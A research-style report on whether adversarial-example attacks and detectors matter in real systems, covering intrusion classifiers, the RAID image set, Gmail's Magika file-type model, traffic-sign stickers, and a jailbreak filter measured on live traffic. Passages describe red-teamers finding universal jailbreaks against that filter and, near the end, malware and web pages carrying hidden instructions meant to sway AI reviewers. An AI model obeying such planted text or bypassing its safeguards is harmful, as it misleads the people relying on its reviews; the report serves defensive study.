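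This is good evidence that high scores against FGSM and PGD depend on those attacks producing unnatural values. It is weaker evidence about real intrusions, because Kumar and colleagues also change features rather than packets. The constraints on real traffic don't necessarily protect a classifier either. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making the attack obey network rules did not make the classifier significantly more robust.

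A researcher who changes features directly can generate any number of altered records, aim them at a particular classifier and detector, and state the epsilon, but may end up testing flows that nobody could send. ASNM's recorded attacks demonstrably worked, but only 565 of them are obfuscated, and nobody designed them against a particular classifier. They correspond to a fairly weak unaware attack. A better test set would start from packets altered to fool both the classifier and the detector, and would record whether each attack still succeeded.

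### Two studies of gradient attacks on intrusion classifiers

In a paper first released in 2023 and revised in March 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy argue that gradient attacks on these systems are mostly impractical because an outsider normally sees neither the classifier's features nor its outputs. They consider an attack practical only if it needs no inside knowledge, changes real packets, and leaves the connection and the malicious purpose intact.

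They found three candidates, each with a drawback. Adding between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets needs no knowledge, but sometimes makes the attack easier to spot. Inferring the classifier's behaviour from response times and dropped packets is slow and unreliable. Training a substitute classifier can work, but in the study they examined, the attacker had half of the target's training data.

They also tested whether retraining protects a classifier whose gradients have leaked. They used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a set of simulated attacks and normal traffic with 80 features per flow, and retrained three classifiers daily. The attacks used gradients from the first day throughout. This table gives the share of malicious flows that each classifier still recognised under PGD:

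| Classifier | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

elShehaby and Matrawy emphasise that accuracy recovered to over 90% after one day. For the simple neural network, however, about one malicious flow in ten still got through, and slightly more did on the following day. The convolutional network had a different problem. On the first day it recognised most attacks but also flagged about 75% of harmless flows, which in practice could be as damaging as missing the attacks.

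The support vector machine's complete recovery is suspicious. The perturbation hid every malicious flow one day and had no effect the next. A given change shifts a linear classifier's score by the same amount for every input, so retraining would have had to change the classifier drastically, even though each day's training data included a sample from earlier days. The attack may not have run correctly on the later days, which is worth checking.

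The test also gives the attacker direct control of the features, which the same paper calls unrealistic. The researchers did this deliberately, to test the simplest form of retraining against a powerful attacker. But the attacker was powerful only on the first day. An attacker who obtained fresh gradients each day would not have this disadvantage, and retraining should have little effect on random padding, which uses no gradients.

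*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) examines which neural network designs resist gradient attacks without any added defence. It uses a corrected version of the same dataset because the original contains errors in its features and labels. The researchers varied the number of layers, the number of features and the activation function across about 2,200 configurations, and attacked them with FGSM, BIM and PGD.

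On average, attacks succeeded less often against networks with fewer layers and against those that used ReLU. Using fewer features also helped, but only down to about 30 of the 123. At an epsilon of 0.5, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 30 features, but more than half the time against deeper, adversarially trained ReLU networks that used every feature. The small network also did nearly as well on unaltered traffic, with an F1 of 0.995, and trained in about eight seconds.

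These results don't establish that small networks are safer. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to its zero gradients, which give the attack less information to use. For the same reason, RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero. An attacker could try replacing ReLU with a smooth function while computing the perturbation, as Zhang and colleagues did when attacking attribution maps.

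The advantage of having fewer features may also be partly artificial. Many of the 123 features are yes-or-no values, such as those for the protocol or the region of the destination, and an epsilon of 0.5 lets an attack set one of them halfway between no and yes. Removing features that no real attacker could alter in this way would reduce the measured success rate without making real intrusions harder. The study measures how often attacks fool the classifier, not whether a separate detector would notice them.

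### RAID and AI-generated images

Classifiers that detect AI-generated images also guard against deception, but here an attacker can change the pixels freely. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) describe a fake image that affected the stock market in 2023. A commercial service classified it as fake with 70% confidence. After they added a perturbation computed on a different classifier, the service classified it as real with 91% confidence.

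RAID contains 216,000 adversarial images for testing such classifiers, which the paper calls detectors and this report calls victim classifiers. The images were made from 24,000 originals, consisting of 4,800 real photographs and four generated versions of each, one from each of four image generators given the photograph's caption. Every original was attacked with PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and CWA, which is designed for attacking several models at once, each at limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255.

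Each attack targeted seven classifiers at once. At every step, the program changed the pixels in the direction that increased the classifiers' average loss. The researchers hoped this would exploit weaknesses common to many classifiers, including ones not used in the attack. Before the attacks, they had retrained four of the seven because the published versions performed badly even on unaltered images from this source.

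Perturbations made against a single classifier mostly fooled others of similar design. Those made for classifiers built on CLIP, for example, barely affected two that used ordinary convolutional networks. Perturbations made against six of the seven classifiers together lowered the remaining one's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks generated pictures above real ones, to between 0.02 and 0.36 at 16/255. Scores can fall below 0.5 because the attack makes real photographs look generated and generated pictures look real.

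The fairest test uses classifiers that other groups had trained independently:

| Classifier | Originals | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Eddoubi and colleagues summarise these drops as an "attack success rate", meaning the percentage by which the AUROC fell, not the share of images that fooled the classifier. This measure makes classifiers that were weak to begin with look more robust. Effort's rate at 16/255 is only 20%, but its AUROC of 0.56 is close to guessing.

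Four more classifiers, which the researchers trained themselves, lost between 9% and 19% of their AUROC at 8/255. Random noise had lowered the AUROC of the original seven by between 10% and 16% across the three limits. Testing these four with noise would show how much of their loss comes from the attack itself and how much would come from any disturbance.

The RAID paper presents the dataset as a screening test. A classifier that fails is not robust, but one that passes may still be fooled by an attack designed for it. The paper also avoids calling the changes imperceptible, since those made at the two larger limits clearly distort the images. All the images are in a lossless format, so the results don't show how well the attack would work after social media sites compress them.

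RAID measures the robustness of classifiers, but it could also test a separate detector of adversarial images, because the release includes the original images. The clean and attacked images contain the same proportions of real and generated pictures, so a detector could not score well just by recognising generated pictures.

Each photograph leads to 50 related images: the photograph, its four generated counterparts, and nine attacked versions of each of those five. The researcher should keep all 50 on the same side of the training and test split. Since 90% of the images are adversarial, a detector that flagged every image would be 90% accurate. The researcher would also need to add noisy controls, save every image in the same format, and run the chosen victim classifier to find out which attacks succeeded. The set would still cover only unaware, gradient-based attacks under L-infinity limits.

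## Evidence from classifiers in use

To find out directly whether a detector's laboratory score holds in practice, someone would have to run the detector on live traffic at its laboratory threshold, then count the attacks it caught and the clean inputs it flagged. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a detector of adversarial images. The closest evidence comes from other systems:

| System | What researchers measured | Bearing on detector scores |
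|---|---|---|
| A filter for chatbot conversations | refusals on a test collection and on live traffic | direct for false alarms, but only in conversations |
| Gmail's malware checks | how often altered files fooled one component, and one delivery through the whole system | indirect, because no component detects adversarial examples |
| Traffic-sign recognition in four cars | whether attacks from academic papers worked | indirect, for the same reason |
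| Phishing filters, incident records and a survey | attackers' methods and access | indirect, but relevant to which attacks a test should include |

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Attacks are much rarer in real traffic than in most test sets. Suppose a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate checks 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial. It would catch 95 attacks and flag 49,995 clean inputs.

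| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Published comparisons often set the false positive rate at 5% or 10%. At 5%, a security team would have to investigate about 527 alarms for each attack it found. The figures in the lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold normally lowers the detection rate as well as the false positive rate, as it did for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector.

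Many laboratory tests are too small to measure the low false positive rates that matter in use. A detector that flags none of 1,000 clean images could still have a false positive rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms in a million clean inputs. Even with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a rate of 0.05% is only five false alarms.

A detector can be useful even when attacks are rare. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector in the example is worth running if a successful attack does at least 526 times as much harm as a false alarm. That could be true for a bank, where a false alarm might mean one more password prompt and a missed attack might mean a stolen transfer, but it is much less likely for a photo-sharing site. At a 0.05% false positive rate, the attack needs to do only about five times as much harm.

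The figure of 100 attacks in a million is invented, and few operators know their real rate. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, recommend checking a random sample of inputs by hand to set an upper limit on the rate. If the sample contains no attacks, the limit is about three divided by the sample size, with 95% confidence. An operator would have to check about 30,000 inputs without finding an attack to show that attacks are rarer than 100 in a million.

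### A filter measured on live traffic

At least one system in a related field has had a very low alarm rate on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at the AI company Anthropic that screens conversations with its Claude language models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

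From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the researchers ran the filter in a shadow deployment, where it processed live traffic without affecting users. It marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. An earlier version had refused 0.38%. The 0.05% includes any queries that deserved refusal, so it is effectively an upper limit on the false positive rate.

The filter keeps refusals low by checking suspicious conversations twice. The first check, which uses the language model's internal activity and takes very little compute, sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that takes more. If the first check had refused those conversations itself, it would have stopped 55,000 in a million. A detector with a 5% false positive rate might therefore still be useful as a first stage, provided that something more accurate reviews what it flags.

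The same paper makes a rare comparison of a test collection with real use. The researchers tuned three earlier versions of the filter to each flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the version with two stages, they tuned the second stage on its own. On production traffic, these versions refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of queries. The WildChat rate was thus of the right order of magnitude but somewhat too high.

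That may not happen with other detectors. The speech detector CODA-OCC, for example, raised far more false alarms on YouTube clips than on audiobooks. WildChat consists of real conversations, so it is probably a better guide to production traffic than CIFAR-10 is to the photographs people upload.

The deployment does not show what share of real attacks the filter catches. Cunningham's group instead relied on red-teamers, people asked to break the system, for evidence of this. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the red-teamers found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The red-teamers could tailor their attacks to the filter's responses. But a detection rate can't be calculated from one success in 198,000 attempts, because many of the attempts were presumably experiments that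 would have failed even without the filter.

The result also depends on who attacks. In tests of an earlier two-stage version, participants in the paid programme found no jailbreak that produced answers to all eight questions with a level of detail similar to an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

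The conversation filter looks for dangerous content, which the attacker wants in the answer and so can disguise but not remove. A detector of adversarial images usually looks for a side effect of the attack, such as unusual noise, which the attacker has no reason to keep. The 0.05% figure is good evidence that a classifier can raise few enough alarms for production use, but it is not evidence that a detector of small perturbations can do the same while still catching attacks.

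### Gmail's malware checks

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked a classifier inside Gmail, with Google's permission. Gmail handles too many attachments to run every malware scanner on every file, so it works in stages:

1. A fast scan looks for the signatures of known malware.
2. Several tools, including a neural network called Magika, work out the file's type.
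3. Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as one for PDFs.

Magika identifies a file's type, not whether the file is malicious. But if it misidentifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF may go to a scanner that is poorly suited to PDFs.

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes, taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file, no matter how long the file is. Google had also released it as open-source software with the same parameters that Gmail used, so the researchers could compute exact gradients. Their attack finds the bytes that most affect Magika's output, tries replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

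To keep the files working, the researchers changed only bytes that other programs ignore, such as comments in a PDF. They tested this on seven common formats. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and with more changes the attack always succeeded. When the files didn't have to keep working, changing five bytes was enough to fool it 90% of the time.

Google could have kept its production model secret and released a different one, but this would have given limited protection. An attacker who trained one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, and training more substitutes raised the rate towards that of a direct attack. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15.

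A cost model from Raff and colleagues helps to show why two percentage points matter. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary classifier, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are adversarial. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary classifier, that the robust one makes errors on attacks only as often as on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. The robust classifier then has the lower cost only if

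z < A · p

If A is 99% and z is two percentage points, at least 2% of all attachments would have to be adversarial. If only 100 in a million were adversarial, a successful attack would have to do about 200 times as much harm as an ordinary error, which might be true of malware.

The researchers chose a defence that scrambles the bytes before the network reads them. It uses a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes many rounds. One round leaves enough of the original pattern for the network to learn from, while more rounds greatly reduce accuracy. Against this defence, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has put the defence into Gmail.

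Attackers could exceed the 20%. Most formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes in the part of the file that matters, and nobody is likely to notice them. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that counting bytes is an imperfect measure of an attacker's effort, and that enough random changes can defeat their defence. An attacker able to test files repeatedly against the production model would also do better than one relying on substitute models.

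### Fooling one component

These percentages describe Magika alone. To get malware through Gmail, Nasr's group also had to get past Gmail's other checks. Gmail blocks any attachment whose name ends in ".exe", and it appears to send every file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner whatever Magika predicts. So the researchers chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, removed its extension, and altered it to fool older file-type tools as well as Magika. Gmail delivered it to another account they controlled.

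This shows that the whole attack was possible, but the demonstration used only one PDF, so it does not give a success rate. The missing extension could also stop the recipient from opening the file. The file opened correctly on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename it.

An invented example shows how the stages combine. Suppose that 30% of an attacker's files pass the signature scan, Magika sends 90% of those to the wrong scanner, and the wrong scanner misses 80% of what it receives. If the right scanner catches everything, 21.6% of the files get through. Reducing Magika's error rate to 20% reduces the total to 4.8%. A test of Magika alone would have reported 90% and 20%. (In reality the stages are unlikely to be independent, so the percentages could not simply be multiplied.)

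A test of one component can also make a system look safer than it is. Gmail's specialised scanners might do very well in a laboratory but would still miss a file that never reached the right scanner. Similarly, the score of an adversarial example detector is a good guide to a system's safety only if the system sends the detector every input, in the form it was trained on, and acts on its alarms.

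### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Claims about attacks on real cars go back several years. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports consistent success against a commercial car in real driving conditions, and describes this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. For a broader test, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent car models from leading brands. (This is a different Wang again.)

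The researchers reproduced three published attacks, known as RP2, SIB and FTE, that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a camera. They designed the stickers on two public models because they had no access to the cars' software. Of the four cars, one recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. That gave ten combinations of car, sign and public model for each attack. They drove past each altered sign three times.

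| Attack | Success against other academic models, from the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The average success rate was 51.6% in the original papers and 6.7% on the cars. The attack that performed best in the laboratory never worked on these cars, although its developers had reported success on a commercial car. Only two combinations worked, both against the stop sign on the same car, and each succeeded in all three runs. The 6.7% average therefore comes entirely from one car with a serious weakness, and no attack worked on the other three.

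Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason is how cars store signs in memory. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed the sign's location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only 35% of drives. Memory helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, because the attack only has to work once. With a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, it makes the car record a false sign on 65% of drives.

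Memory alone cannot explain the results on the cars. The car that both attacks fooled had a memory for stop signs, and no attack fooled the one car without this kind of memory. Differences between the cars' recognition models and the two public ones probably mattered too.

The researchers tested at 5 miles per hour, the limit in the car park they used. From 50 metres away, a car has about 22 seconds to recognise a sign at that speed, but only four to five seconds at 25 miles per hour. Hiding a sign may therefore be easier on a real street than it was in these tests.

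None of the cars had a known detector of adversarial signs, so the study does not test detection scores. It shows that attack results can transfer poorly from academic models to products. A detection test that uses stickers designed for an academic model may consist mostly of attacks that would fail on a real car.

### What attackers are known to do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given adversarial defences a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

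Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the network gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. They have published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

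This is some of the best evidence about real attackers, but the sample includes only pages that the network classified with low confidence. It misses well-made adversarial pages, because the network would have classified them as harmless with high confidence and the experts would not have seen them.

Apruzzese's group suggest that gradient attacks are rare because attackers choose the method that works for the least money and effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the attack with fewer queries may well have taken more working time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that the group found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three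 gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

Real systems also give attackers little useful feedback. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that rely on many attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Because the verdict takes time and depends on several layers, spammers struggle to tell which change to a message affected it.

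The Gmail study is a partial counterexample. Writing malware that hides its behaviour takes skill and time, whereas a gradient attack on Magika applied a known method to a public model. Nasr and colleagues argue that an attacker would have good reason to compute gradients in this case, but they do not report that any attacker had done so.

Raff and colleagues reviewed supposedly real-world cases, mainly from a list kept by MITRE. They counted a case as real only if it happened outside academia and someone intended harm, and many cases did not qualify. In one well-known example, people worked out which text made the antivirus product Cylance treat a file as safe, then added that text to malware. Raff's group classifies this as a weakness that was disclosed to the company and that attackers had a clear reason to exploit, but may not have. Some other attacks make little sense outside a laboratory.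 For example, a printed sticker on a hat may defeat face recognition, but any guard who sees it can tell that the wearer has something to hide.

For network intrusions, elShehaby and Matrawy could still cite the lack of any concrete evidence of a gradient attack in May 2026.

### How much missing records prove

Successful gradient attacks may go unreported. Someone who receives a spam message or malicious file has no reason to wonder how the sender crafted it, and a company that discovers the attack might fix the problem quietly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) raises both possibilities and notes that the AI Incident Database depends on news reports and public submissions.

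The same study examined 319 incidents from 2011 to 2024 that affected AI companies. Model theft and adversarial examples together made up less than 10% of them. The study also looked at how 264 AI companies accept reports of security flaws, and found no reporting channel at 36% of them. Only five policies mentioned adversarial examples, and four of those accepted reports of them.

The database had grown to 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to a tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That total covers every kind of harm, so it does not update the 2022 search by Apruzzese's group.

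If each gradient attack had a 1% chance of being noticed, reported and correctly described, the chance of finding none on record would be 82% after 20 attacks and about 0.004% after 1,000. The empty record is therefore reasonable evidence against widespread gradient attacks, unless the chance of such a report is far below 1%, but very weak evidence against occasional ones.

More recent reports describe attackers targeting AI systems without using gradients. *AI Evasion*, from the security company Check Point's research group, describes malware uploaded in June 2025 that contained a message to any AI model that might analyse it. The report calls this the first documented case of malware trying to persuade an AI model that it is harmless, and says the attempt failed. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research group of another security company, reported its first observed case of someone using hidden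 instructions on a web page to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Such text is a kind of adversarial example, but anyone can write it, and a detector trained to find faint noise in photographs would not detect it.

### How much access outsiders have

An attacker who wants to use gradients needs some access to the classifier. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both submit inputs and see the model's internals, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported the access needed for a black-box attack.

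| Queries that outsiders can make | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

The survey compares these answers with eleven black-box attacks, eight of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Because few companies set a limit in that range, the survey recommends that research concentrate on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher, and 24.1% of respondents allowed at least 1,000.

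The 4.1% figure may understate the risk from gradient-based attacks. Respondents could report only the access they knew about, and almost half said they adapted models made by others. If the original model is public, an attacker can compute gradients on it and hope the attack transfers to the adapted model. The survey also measured the access available to attackers, not how often they attacked. Grosse's group suggest limited access may partly explain why so few incidents are known, though they cite an earlier survey in which practitioners did report evasion attacks.

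The answers also suggest the standard image sets differ from much of the data companies use. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 numbers, fewer than even a CIFAR-10 image contains. About 36% needed results in real time, which would rule out a detector as slow as ML-LOO is on large photographs.

### Measuring misses on live traffic

An operator could measure a detector's false alarms fairly easily with a shadow deployment like Anthropic's. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a million inputs would produce about 500 false alarms, few enough for people to check them all.

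Missed attacks are much harder to count. In the example with 100 attacks and a 95% detection rate, five missed attacks would be among the 999,405 inputs that the detector passed. Someone who checked 10,000 of those inputs at random would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one missed attack, and might not recognise it.

The operator could instead plant adversarial examples in the traffic and count how many the detector caught. This would test the detector on real equipment, with whatever resizing and compression the system applies, and show whether the rest of the system acted on the alarms. But the planted examples would come from the operator's own attack programs, so the detection rate would still depend on how well those programs imitated real attackers.
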